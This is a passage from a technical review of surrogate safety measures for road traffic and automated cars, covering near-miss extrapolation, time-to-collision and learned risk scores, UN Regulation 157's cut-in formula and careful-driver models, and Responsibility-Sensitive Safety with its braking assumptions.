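*Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the approach to whole road corridors. According to Salah and colleagues, researchers in this area now also study near misses between vehicles and infrastructure, and they aim to estimate crash risk over short periods rather than years. Such estimates are hard to check. If the risk at a junction doubles from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50,000 for 15 minutes, there will almost certainly be no crash either way, so analysts can test the estimates only by pooling a great many of them.

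### Whether near misses and crashes have the same causes

All these methods extrapolate from encounters that ended without a crash. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) states the assumption that the process is smooth enough for observed values to indicate what happens at unobserved levels. Critics object that near misses and severe crashes may have different causes. A short PET often comes from an alert, impatient driver who deliberately leaves little margin, whereas a fatal right-angle crash may come from a drunk driver who never saw the red light.

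Suppose alert drivers cause one crash per 1,000 hours at a junction. Once every 200 hours, a driver also runs the red light without noticing it, and one in five of these drivers hits someone. This adds another crash per 1,000 hours, doubling the crash rate. But an eight-hour recording has a 96% chance of containing no inattentive driver, so a distribution fitted to it will usually miss half the risk.

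The usual reply is that the same mistakes mostly end without a crash. Four out of five of these inattentive drivers hit nobody, so a long enough recording will contain near misses with the same cause as the crashes. Researchers can also fit a separate model to each type of collision, as the Purdue study did for right-angle crashes. This works in principle, but it requires hundreds of hours of recordings rather than eight, and collisions of the same type can have different causes.

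Some evidence suggests that crashes begin as ordinary encounters. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, compared 658 reconstructed crashes with 40,417 conflicts that ended without one. Three seconds before impact or closest approach, TTC ranked the crash as riskier in only about 57% of random pairs of one crash and one conflict (guessing would give 50%). The best measure tested reached 69%. These results fit the idea of a continuous scale from conflict to crash, but they would also fit if the decisive difference were something not reflected in positions and speeds, such as a driver looking at a phone.

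### Warning in a single encounter

Cheng and colleagues used the same crashes to test how early each measure could warn of a collision. To make the comparison fair, they set each measure's threshold so that it would give a false alarm in the same share of 44,180 ordinary conflicts recorded in Germany, China and the United States. They then replayed the crashes and counted a warning only if it stayed on until the last moment before impact.

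Their own measure, evasive acceleration, extends required deceleration to two dimensions. Let r⁰(τ) be the relative position of the two road users τ seconds from now if neither reacts, and let C be the set of relative positions in which they overlap. Evasive acceleration is the size of the smallest constant relative acceleration that keeps them apart:

$$\mathrm{EA}=\min_{\mathbf a}\lVert\mathbf a\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbf r^0(\tau)+\tfrac12\mathbf a\tau^2\notin C\ \text{ for all }\tau\text{ up to the time horizon}.$$

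For example, a car closing at 10 metres per second on a stationary car 30 metres ahead needs 1.67 m/s² of braking to stop in time. Moving 1.8 metres sideways in the 3 seconds available takes only 2 × 1.8/3² = 0.4 m/s², so the evasive acceleration is at most 0.4 m/s². This low value is reassuring if the next lane is empty, but it badly understates the danger if there is a lorry in that lane. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all directions as equally easy and considers only two road users at a time.

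The table shows the median warning time before impact.

| Share of ordinary conflicts that set off an alarm | TTC | Two-dimensional TTC | Evasive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 5% | 0.7 s | 1.2 s | 1.6 s |
| 1% | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 1.2 s |
| 0.5% | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 1.1 s |

At the 10% setting, an alarm would sound about every 3.8 minutes in city traffic, which few drivers would put up with. At 0.5%, it would sound about every 77 minutes, but a driver who takes 1.4 seconds to respond would usually get no benefit from any of the three measures. An automatic brake could still slow the car before the crash. Braking at 8 m/s² cuts speed by 2.4 m/s in 0.3 seconds and by 8.8 m/s in 1.1 seconds, which could decide whether someone survives.

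Cheng and colleagues also calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome each measure removes. Over the last three seconds, TTC removes an average of 21% and evasive acceleration 54%. A tenth of a second before impact, ordinary TTC still removes only 31%, while two-dimensional TTC removes 97%. Ordinary TTC presumably does worse because many of the crashes involved vehicles that were not following one another. Combining TTC with evasive acceleration removes almost no more uncertainty than evasive acceleration alone.

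The advantage over one-dimensional TTC is too large to dismiss, but its size is less certain. The crashes came from reconstructions and the ordinary conflicts from traffic recordings, so differences in how the two sets were made may have made them easier to distinguish with some measures. Cheng and colleagues were also testing a measure they had invented, and their results cover only whether a crash happens, not how severe it is.

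Lead time before a crash doesn't show whether the driver could still have avoided it. Yan, Feng and colleagues, in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, therefore compare measures with the moment when a collision becomes unavoidable. They replay a recorded drive, so they know how every other vehicle will move, and search at each moment for any steering and braking that would have prevented the collision. If none exists, the collision is unavoidable. A useful measure has to cross its threshold by that moment, and preferably earlier.

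The test used three simulated scenarios and three measures. The first measure was time to collision (TTC) with a threshold of 1 second. The second, the PEGASUS Criticality Metric, is based on the gentlest maneuver that would avoid a crash if other vehicles held their speed and heading. The third, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM), assumes that the other vehicle tries to cause a crash while the car does its best to avoid one.

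- In a harmless overtaking manoeuvre, only MPrISM gave a false alarm. It assumed that the other car would swerve across, and it represented each car as a circle, which made both of them too wide.
- In a crash after an aggressive cut-in, MPrISM crossed its threshold in time. TTC did not, because the other car was still in the next lane, and the PEGASUS metric did not because it left out the rest of the swerve.
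- In a crash between two cars moving into the same lane, all three failed. TTC was infinite because the car in front was the faster one.

Three scenarios are too few to establish how often each measure fails, but they show why it fails. The method also assumes that the other vehicles would have moved the same way whatever the car did. This is reasonable over a second or so but less so over longer periods, when a driver who sees a car swerving will usually react.

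### Different measures, different results

Safety measures rest on different assumptions, so two of them can give opposite results for the same driving. Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, applied 33 measures, in 51 variants, to one car following another. They used recordings from German motorways, which contained no collisions, and 1,554 track tests of crash-avoidance systems, some of which ended in a collision. They checked whether measures that produce a number agreed on which of two moments was riskier, and whether measures that give a yes or no gave the same answer.

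Agreement between measures averaged 0.65, where 1 means complete agreement. It ranged from 0.52 for numerical measures on the motorway to 0.92 for yes-or-no measures on the test track. The 0.52 is close to chance, since two measures that ordered moments at random, without ties, would agree half the time. Agreement as high as 0.92 can also arise largely by chance. Two measures that each flagged a random 5% of moments as dangerous would agree on 90% of them, because both would leave most moments unflagged. TTC and modified TTC, which differ only in whether they include acceleration, agreed on 67% of comparisons on the motorway.

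Whether this matters depends on the decision. Singh and colleagues also compared five of the cars from the track tests.

| | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (×10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | **2.87** |
| Moments with TTC below 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | **20.3%** | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Moments that MPrISM flags as unsafe | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.08% | **1.2%** |
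| Statistical estimate of the risk of becoming unsafe (×10⁻⁵) | 277 | 395 | 809 | **1,636** | 545 |

Three different cars rank worst, depending on the measure. But TTC, MPrISM and the collision rate all rank cars 5 and 7 as the bottom two, so an engineer using any of these measures would examine the same two cars first. TTC is less helpful for deciding which cars are good enough. Car 4 spent nearly as much time with a TTC below 3 seconds as car 7, but it had no collisions, while car 7 had the highest collision rate.

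### Measures learned from data

A fixed formula gives the same result for the same positions and speeds, whatever the setting. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on everyday driving to predict how much space road users normally keep in a given situation. Their generalized surrogate safety measure (GSSM), which can be trained without crash data, treats an unusually small gap as risky and uses extreme value theory to judge how extreme it is.

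In the version that later researchers adapted, the logarithm of the gap s follows a bell curve whose mean μ and spread σ depend on the situation. The score is the probability that a normal gap would be larger than the present one:

$$\text{score}=1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln s-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the median gap in some situation is 20 metres and σ is 0.5, a gap of 10 metres scores 0.92. In a slow queue where the median is 8 metres, the same gap scores 0.33.

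Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object that unusual is not the same as dangerous. A strange but harmless arrangement of vehicles can score highly, and a model trained on crowded motorways where everyone tailgates will rate tailgating as normal even though it is hazardous.

Their alternative starts from the observation that nobody can say what the risk was at each moment before a crash, but it is often clear which of two moments was more dangerous. They built about 10,000 such pairs for each training run from three sources. A moment just before a crash or near-crash ranks above an earlier one in the same event, and a moment from a dangerous event ranks above one from normal driving. A copy of a situation with a smaller gap or a higher closing speed ranks above the original. A neural network then learns a score R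 such that the probability of moment i being riskier than moment j is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

A difference of 2 in the score corresponds to 88% confidence in the order.

Li and colleagues trained the network on the 100-Car Study and tested it on events held back from training and on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study not used in training. The table shows the average share of safe sequences that had no false alarms when the measure detected at least 90% of the dangerous ones. It also shows the longest average warning time at which at least 90% of alarms were correct.

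| | 100-Car: safe sequences without an alarm | 100-Car: warning time | SHRP2: safe sequences without an alarm | SHRP2: warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 80.1% | 3.3 s | 52.0% | 1.8 s |
| GSSM | 82.8% | 3.5 s | 76.5% | 2.6 s |
| Network trained on comparisons | 97.1% | 4.3 s | 85.9% | 6.0 s |

Both learned measures beat TTC, by a wider margin on the unfamiliar data. But the test was easier than real traffic because Li and colleagues left out safe sequences with braking harder than 1.5 m/s², which removed many of the ordinary situations most likely to cause false alarms. They also counted warning time from the first alarm, even if that alarm then stopped, so their warning times are not comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues.

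Dangerous events were also far more common in the test than on the road. The 100-Car data contained 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones. When the network caught 90% of the dangerous ones, 99.4% of its alarms were correct, which implies a false alarm in roughly 0.7% of safe sequences. If only one encounter in 10,000 were dangerous, the same network would give about 80 false alarms for every correct one.

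A simpler method did almost as well as the network. Li and colleagues combined GSSM with the emergency index, a measure of the braking needed to avoid a conflict, and trained only the scaling and weights. On the 100-Car data, this method raised no alarms in 96.1% of safe sequences, compared with 97.1% for the network. Combining two existing measures therefore achieves much of the improvement over any single measure.

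Learned measures can also do badly on data unlike their training data. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on 1,656 simulated driving sequences and reported the probability that each measure rates a random sequence with a collision as riskier than a random sequence without one. GSSM, which was not retrained for the test, reached only 0.57, below PET at 0.67 and the versions of TTC at 0.65 to 0.69. One possible reason is that what is normal on real roads may not be normal in a simulator. The lowest-scoring version of TTC was also at a disadvantage, because its geometric check for overlapping vehicles can miss contacts that the simulator recorded.

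Luo and colleagues' own measure, FutureRisk, reached 0.79. It scores a drive afterwards, using what the other vehicles actually did, so it can't serve as a warning. They trained it partly on hard braking and swerving, as signs of a near miss. Without this part of the training, FutureRisk was slightly better at identifying collisions in the simulated data, at 0.82. But among sequences without a collision, its correlation with the severity of evasive action fell from 0.28 to 0.08.

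## Time thresholds in vehicle approval rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses a time-to-collision (TTC) value to determine which crashes an automated car is legally required to avoid. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane at up to 130 km/h while the driver stays available to take over. These systems may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. A manufacturer needs approval for each type of vehicle, and countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals.

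An obvious hazard on such roads is the cut-in, in which a slower car moves over from the next lane into the gap ahead. The automated car must avoid hitting it if

$$\mathrm{TTC}_{\text{LaneIntrusion}}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s},$$

where v_rel is the closing speed. Testers take the TTC at the moment when the intruding car's front tyre crosses a line 0.3 metres beyond the outer edge of the lane marking.

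The formula is the expression for required deceleration with a reaction time, v/(2(TTC − R)), solved for TTC. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a after a delay of R seconds avoids the crash if TTC > R + v/(2a). The regulation sets a at 6 m/s² and R at 0.35 seconds.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds. The rule therefore requires the automated car to avoid a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but not one that cuts in 11 metres ahead.

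| Closing speed | Duty begins above a TTC of | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 3.8 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 11.8 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 40.3 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 2.85 s | 85.5 m |

Because the formula's limit rises with closing speed, fast and slow cars must brake equally hard, which would not be true with a single TTC threshold.

The 6 m/s² is close to the most that tyres can deliver on a wet road, so on a dry road the rule requires much less than the car can do. A car closing at 30 metres per second that brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay could avoid a crash from a gap of 67 metres, but the rule requires it to do so only from 85.5 metres. The 0.35-second delay is more demanding. If the braking force takes half a second to build up evenly, the build-up adds about as much distance as a quarter-second delay, which leaves a tenth of a second for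 everything else.

### Cut-ins outside the duty

The duty applies only if the other car's sideways movement has also been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its tyre reaches the reference line. A car 1.9 metres wide, starting from the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, has about 1.1 metres to cover, so the condition excludes it if it moves sideways faster than roughly 1.5 metres per second. The condition also excludes a car that emerges late from behind a lorry.

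The formula also applies only if the other car keeps a constant speed along the road, so it does not cover a car that brakes while cutting in. Another clause requires the automated car to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, but not if that car has just cut in closer than the minimum following distance. Neither clause therefore covers a driver who cuts into a short gap and then brakes hard, which is a dangerous manoeuvre that real drivers sometimes make.

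In these cases, the manufacturer must still ensure that the system does not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy, and that it performs at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. A general clause also forbids the system from causing crashes that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex provides two computer models of a careful driver to help decide which crashes such a driver could have prevented. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the situation counts as preventable.

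### Two models of a careful driver

Both models can brake but not steer. The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "threshold model" and "fuzzy model" describe them better.

The threshold model does not react to another car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, which allows for ordinary wandering. The model then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches its full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after another 0.6 seconds. It brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) that the regulation gives no source or reason for these values, although Japan's carmakers have published some background.

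The 1.15-second delay is the same however fast the other car moves over. When a car 1.9 metres wide leaves the wandering zone of a 3.5-metre lane, its side is about 0.4 metres from the marking. If it drifts at 0.5 metres per second, it is 0.15 metres over the line when the model starts to brake, and at 1.5 metres per second it is 1.3 metres over.

The 2-second limit doesn't change with closing speed either. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, 2 seconds is 60 metres, but the model needs about 68 metres to stop closing on the other car. The model will therefore crash even if the other car has been drifting across in plain view for five seconds.

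The fuzzy model replaces yes-or-no tests with degrees of danger between 0 and 1. It first checks whether the other car, at its present sideways speed, would reach the automated car's path before the automated car got past. If so, it calculates two values:

- The proactive value, P, rises above zero when the gap is too short for comfortable braking of 4 m/s² if the other car suddenly brakes at 7 m/s².
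- The critical value, C, rises above zero when comfortable braking would be too weak even if the other car kept its speed.

After a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the model brakes at

$$b=\begin{cases}4P & \text{if } C=0\\ 4+2C & \text{if } C>0\end{cases}\quad\text{m/s}^2.$$

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s and a car 70 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 15 m/s. The TTC is 7 seconds, but P is already 0.53, so the fuzzy model brakes at 2.1 m/s² if the other car is drifting towards it at about 0.2 m/s or more. C stays at zero until the gap falls below 20 metres and reaches 1 at 15.8 metres, where the braking reaches its maximum of 6 m/s². The threshold model does not brake until the gap is below 20 metres.

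In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (2024), Alms, Couéraud and Wagner tested the formula and both models in simulated cut-ins, with sideways speeds of up to 3 metres per second and starting gaps of up to 60 metres. They included Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), an alternative set of minimum distances and responses. The table shows the share of cut-ins that ended in a collision.

| | Up to 60 km/h | 70–130 km/h |
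|---|---|---|
| Threshold model | 25.5% | 26.9% |
| Cut-in formula | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Fuzzy model | 5.6% | 11.5% |
| RSS | 5.3% | 10.4% |

These figures show that one regulation contains three quite different standards, but they are not crash rates for real roads, where violent swerves are much rarer than gentle lane changes. At low speeds, the threshold model would class one in four of these cut-ins as unpreventable, and the fuzzy model about one in eighteen. Alms and colleagues say that even a simple real system could exceed some of the regulation's requirements, and they could not tell whether the drafters intended this.

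### Replaying real near-crashes

Simulated cut-ins can show that the models differ, but not which one resembles a careful driver. To find out, Olleja and colleagues replayed near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. A search of the database found 685 events, only three of them crashes. An earlier project had time to review 209 of the near-crashes and kept 51. It excluded events such as those in very slow traffic, those where the driver steered instead of braking, and those in which distraction played a part. Another 13 were dropped because of poor video or unclear braking, leaving 38.

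For each event, the researchers reconstructed the other car's path from the video and removed the driver's reaction by holding the speed constant from the moment the driver's car began to slow. They then used each model to determine when the car would brake. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the driver | 7 | 28 |
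| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

In all three crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast, and a fixed delay does the most harm in such cases. None of the four events without braking ended in a crash. In three of them, the TTC was still above 2 seconds after the delay, and then rose because the other car was accelerating. In the fourth, removing the driver's reaction changed the situation so much that the car was already overtaking when the model detected the cut-in.

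The drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63% of events, compared with 35% for the threshold model and 71% for the fuzzy model. The fuzzy model braked more than 2 seconds before the driver in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model seems neither competent nor careful, while the fuzzy model may be too careful. If a model reacts too slowly, a car can match it and still crash where people don't. If it brakes too early, it may avoid crashes that no human could have prevented, so manufacturers have to meet a stricter standard than the regulation describes. A car that copied this early braking could also annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind. The researchers take no position on whether regulations should contain driver models, but argue that any such models need to be tested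 against both near-crashes and crashes.

The choice of events favours the human drivers. By definition, the driver avoids the crash in a near-crash, so the human total had to be zero and neither model could beat it. The sample leaves out crashes that a model would have avoided but the driver did not. Three crashes in 24 events is 13%, but with so few events the underlying rate could plausibly be from 3% to 32%.

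The timing comparison is also biased because it counts a driver's reaction from when the car slowed by 0.2 m/s². Lifting off the accelerator can cause that much slowing, so part of the half-second difference may be the time a foot takes to reach the brake. The drivers were also young, with 66% under 35 compared with 32% of American licence holders. Inexperience may have made them slower to notice hazards, while leaving out distracted drivers probably made the group safer. These problems only slightly weaken the case against the threshold model, because its own parameters clearly explain its crashes.

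### The case for a fixed line

Regulators still have good reasons to want a number. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticises a draft European rule that required an automated car to leave "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front but didn't define the term. Two test engineers could watch the same cut-in and disagree about whether the car had passed. With the formula in Regulation 157, they only have to measure the speeds and the gap. This is particularly useful when a car approved in one country can be sold in another, because the second country relies on the first one's tests.

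A formula also covers every combination of speed and gap, so testers can choose a cut-in that the manufacturer has not rehearsed and still know in advance whether the car has to avoid it. After a crash, an investigator with the recorded movements can apply the same test. A published number can also be shown to be wrong, since anyone can replay near-crashes with a 0.4-second perception time but not with a requirement for "sufficient space".

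None of this makes a particular number correct. The cut-in formula comes from physics, but delegates had to negotiate the values in it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), an online record of the negotiations, they still treated the formula's terms as an open item in February 2020, four months before the UN adopted the regulation.

### Newer rules without a fixed line

The UN has not extended this approach to automated driving in general. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules on 24 June 2026 that also cover fully driverless cars. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a separate UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than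 a fifth of them object.

The draft global regulation contained no "objective and quantitative performance requirements", according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley. For example, it required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but gave no formula for deciding whether the system had caused one. Manufacturers instead submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also report on safety once the cars are on the road. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that both drafts relied more on safety cases and reporting than on strict pass/fail criteria.

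The competent and careful driver remains the benchmark, but as a general concept. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply it. Reference driver models are one of several options, and the guidance does not presume that any is better than the others. A manufacturer could therefore still use a TTC threshold in its safety case, and the approval authority would have to judge whether the threshold was a good one.

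This is probably unavoidable for cars that drive in cities, since no formula for cut-ins covers a child stepping out between parked vans. But it makes approvals harder to compare, and an outside researcher can't test a threshold that appears only in a manufacturer's confidential file. Reports from the road will reveal some bad choices, but only after the cars are in use. Some countries may also add their own detail. China's representative said in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on the global draft with more detailed provisions. Regulation 157 remains separate, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so the cut-in formula still applies to automated lane keeping.

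## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Regulation 157 defines which crashes an automated car must avoid. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is more ambitious because it sets minimum distances and required reactions for every moment of driving, with a proof that a car obeying them never causes a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while working at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

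"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that society would accept automated cars only if they killed people a thousand times less often than human drivers do, or about once in a billion hours of driving. Verifying that rate on the road would take some 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would restart the count. The paper also argues against using near misses as a substitute, including the common count of how often a safety driver has to take over, because the ratio of near-accidents to accidents can be expected to change in rare, difficult cases.

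No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. On a motorway with traffic on every side, it can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. The guarantee therefore covers only crashes that the car itself causes. To define these, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned the legal duty of care, the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others, into formulas based on five common-sense rules:

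1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the car ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when you move into their lane.
3. Do not insist on your priority if another road user fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something blocks your view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do so safely, that is, without bringing about a different one.

### The safe distance, term by term

The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The follower is at a safe distance if it could stop behind the leader in the worst case that RSS allows for. In that case, the leader suddenly brakes at a rate b_max, and the follower keeps accelerating at a rate a for a response time ρ. The follower then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking that RSS permits.

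Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 1-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². The leader brakes at 8 m/s².

- Before braking, the follower covers 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s.
- While braking from 22 m/s, it covers 22²/(2 × 4) = 60.5 metres.
- The leader covers 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres before it stops.

The follower travels 81.5 metres and the leader 25, so the gap between them must be at least 56.5 metres. With v_r for the rear car's speed and v_f for the front car's, the general formula is

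$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop, so the proof must also rule out a crash before they stop. During the response time, the leader slows while the follower speeds up, so the follower's speed relative to the leader rises. Then both brake, but the leader brakes harder, so the relative speed keeps rising until the leader stops. Once the gap starts to shrink, it therefore keeps shrinking until the follower stops. This means the gap is smallest either at the start or when the follower has stopped, and the formula keeps it from falling below zero at both moments.

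A gap shorter than d_min is a dangerous situation, and the follower must make a proper response. During the response time, its acceleration may not exceed a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off until the distance is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying these rules never hits the one ahead. Each dangerous period begins just as the gap falls to d_min, which is long enough for the response to work. The period ends with the car either at a safe distance or stationary, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

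RSS defines a safety envelope, a set of states from which a specified response provably avoids a crash if certain assumptions hold. When one car follows another, the leader must not reverse or brake harder than b_max, the follower must be able to brake at b_min, and the two must be a safe distance apart when the danger begins. A car that cuts in too close violates the last assumption, which is why about one in twenty of the low-speed cut-ins that Alms and colleagues simulated still ended in a collision under RSS.

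The required distance changes a great deal with the values chosen:

| Change to the example | Minimum distance | Time gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Follower brakes at 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 3.8 s |
| Follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m | 1.7 s |
| Leader could stop dead | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |

The row with the shorter response time uses sample values that Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, takes from a study of everyday driving. The last row treats every car ahead as stationary. This is the safest assumption about how hard that car can brake, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values, because each value determines what a driver may assume about everyone else.

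### Tailgating at an infinite time-to-collision

Two cars travelling at a steady 20 m/s with 10 metres between them have an infinite time-to-collision (TTC), yet their gap is 46.5 metres shorter than the RSS distance in the example. In the worst case, the follower would hit the leader after about 1.5 seconds at a relative speed of nearly 12 m/s. The two measures differ because the RSS distance accounts for what the leader could do next, while TTC is based on its current motion.

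For the same reason, harmless traffic routinely violates RSS. A driver 30 metres behind another at 20 m/s is following at 1.5 seconds, which is ordinary on a busy road but 26.5 metres short of the example distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers often leave much less than 1.5 seconds. An RSS violation is evidence that a crash would follow if the leader braked hard, but leaders usually don't brake hard.

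### Who has to respond

Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. This distance assumes the worst case, in which both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways. With a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s², two cars holding their lanes need 0.25 metres between them, plus a small allowance for wobble. If one of them is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need about 2.1 metres.

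A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the duty to act depends on which of them became too short last. If one car was already behind another in the same lane and the gap ahead shrank, the follower must brake. If the cars were already side by side and one drifted toward the other, the drifting car must stop doing so. Anyone who fails to respond properly is responsible for the resulting crash. The tailgater in the example is therefore responsible if he hits the leader, unless the leader created the 10-metre gap by just having cut in, in which case the leader is responsible.

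When two cars approach each other on a narrow road, both must brake, so the formula adds their stopping distances instead of subtracting one from the other. At 10 m/s each, with the example's values, they need 58 metres between them. Where routes cross, the car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other's path. Even a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so.

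A car calculates its response to each neighbour separately and follows the strictest one. This works because the duties never conflict. RSS doesn't require a car to speed up whenever someone approaches fast from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate and brake at once. When another driver fails to respond, the fifth rule requires the car to brake harder or swerve if that would prevent the crash without breaching its duties to everyone else. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the full set of rules, a result they call "utopia".

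### Unknown brakes and unknown roads

The proof assumes the braking rates are known. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) asked how a real car would determine them. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast.

Grip varies with the road surface, and on a descent gravity works against the brakes. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, a car can brake at 2.9 m/s² on the flat but at only 2.0 m/s² on a 10% descent. From 20 m/s, the descent lengthens the braking distance from 68 to 102 metres. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the brakes cannot slow the car on that slope. In a bend, steering uses part of the grip, leaving less for braking.

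Braking also depends on the vehicles and their drivers. The follower's brakes may be hot, wet or worn, while the leader may have better tyres than standard or a driver who can press the pedal harder. Measuring average friction along the road helps only a little, because braking depends on the surface under each tyre. In snow, a leader can brake hard on cleared tracks while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

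A designer could keep the proof by making worst-case assumptions throughout, but people would not want the car. Koopman and colleagues calculated distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of half a second. The table shows some of their results, with braking as a fraction of gravitational acceleration, g.

| Leader's hardest braking | Follower can be sure of only 0.05 g | Follower can be sure of 0.3 g | Follower can be sure of 0.6 g |
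|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 g | 663.5 m | 68.2 m | 8.8 m |
| 1 g | 695.3 m | 100.1 m | 40.5 m |
| No known limit | 727.2 m | 131.9 m | 72.4 m |

A car that always assumed ice under its own tyres and no limit on how hard the car ahead could brake would stay 29 seconds behind. A car that assumed good conditions could follow at a distance drivers would consider normal, but its safety proof would not hold on ice.

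Koopman and colleagues also found collisions that the original formula misses. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s and the follower has better brakes. The leader starts braking at 4 m/s², and the follower keeps its speed for a response time of 1 second before braking at 8 m/s². The follower needs 45 metres to stop and the leader needs 50, so the formula gives −5 metres, which counts as a required distance of zero.

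With no initial gap, though, the follower would hit the leader long before either stopped. During the response time, the leader slows to 16 m/s and the follower gains 2 metres on it. The follower gains another 2 metres over the next second, until both cars are travelling at 12 m/s, and then it drops back. The corrected formula accounts for the moment when the speeds are equal and gives a minimum initial gap of 4 metres.

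The 2017 proof remains valid because it states as a condition that the leader brakes harder than the follower. Hasuo repeats this condition and calls it "crucial". But the formula still produces a number when a programmer enters values that break it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this more likely by suggesting a higher b_min for robotic cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. In the example, the relative speed never exceeds 4 m/s, so the error matters more for the claim of proof than for the severity of a collision.

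To make the distances usable again, Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to drive, into many small domains. One might cover flat, dry dual carriageways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another hills with patches of ice. Each has firm limits on friction, slope and braking, so engineers can prove that a distance is safe in it and check the worst case on a test track. The car selects a domain using maps, temperature and recent weather, and it can switch early, for instance before a bridge when the air is near freezing.

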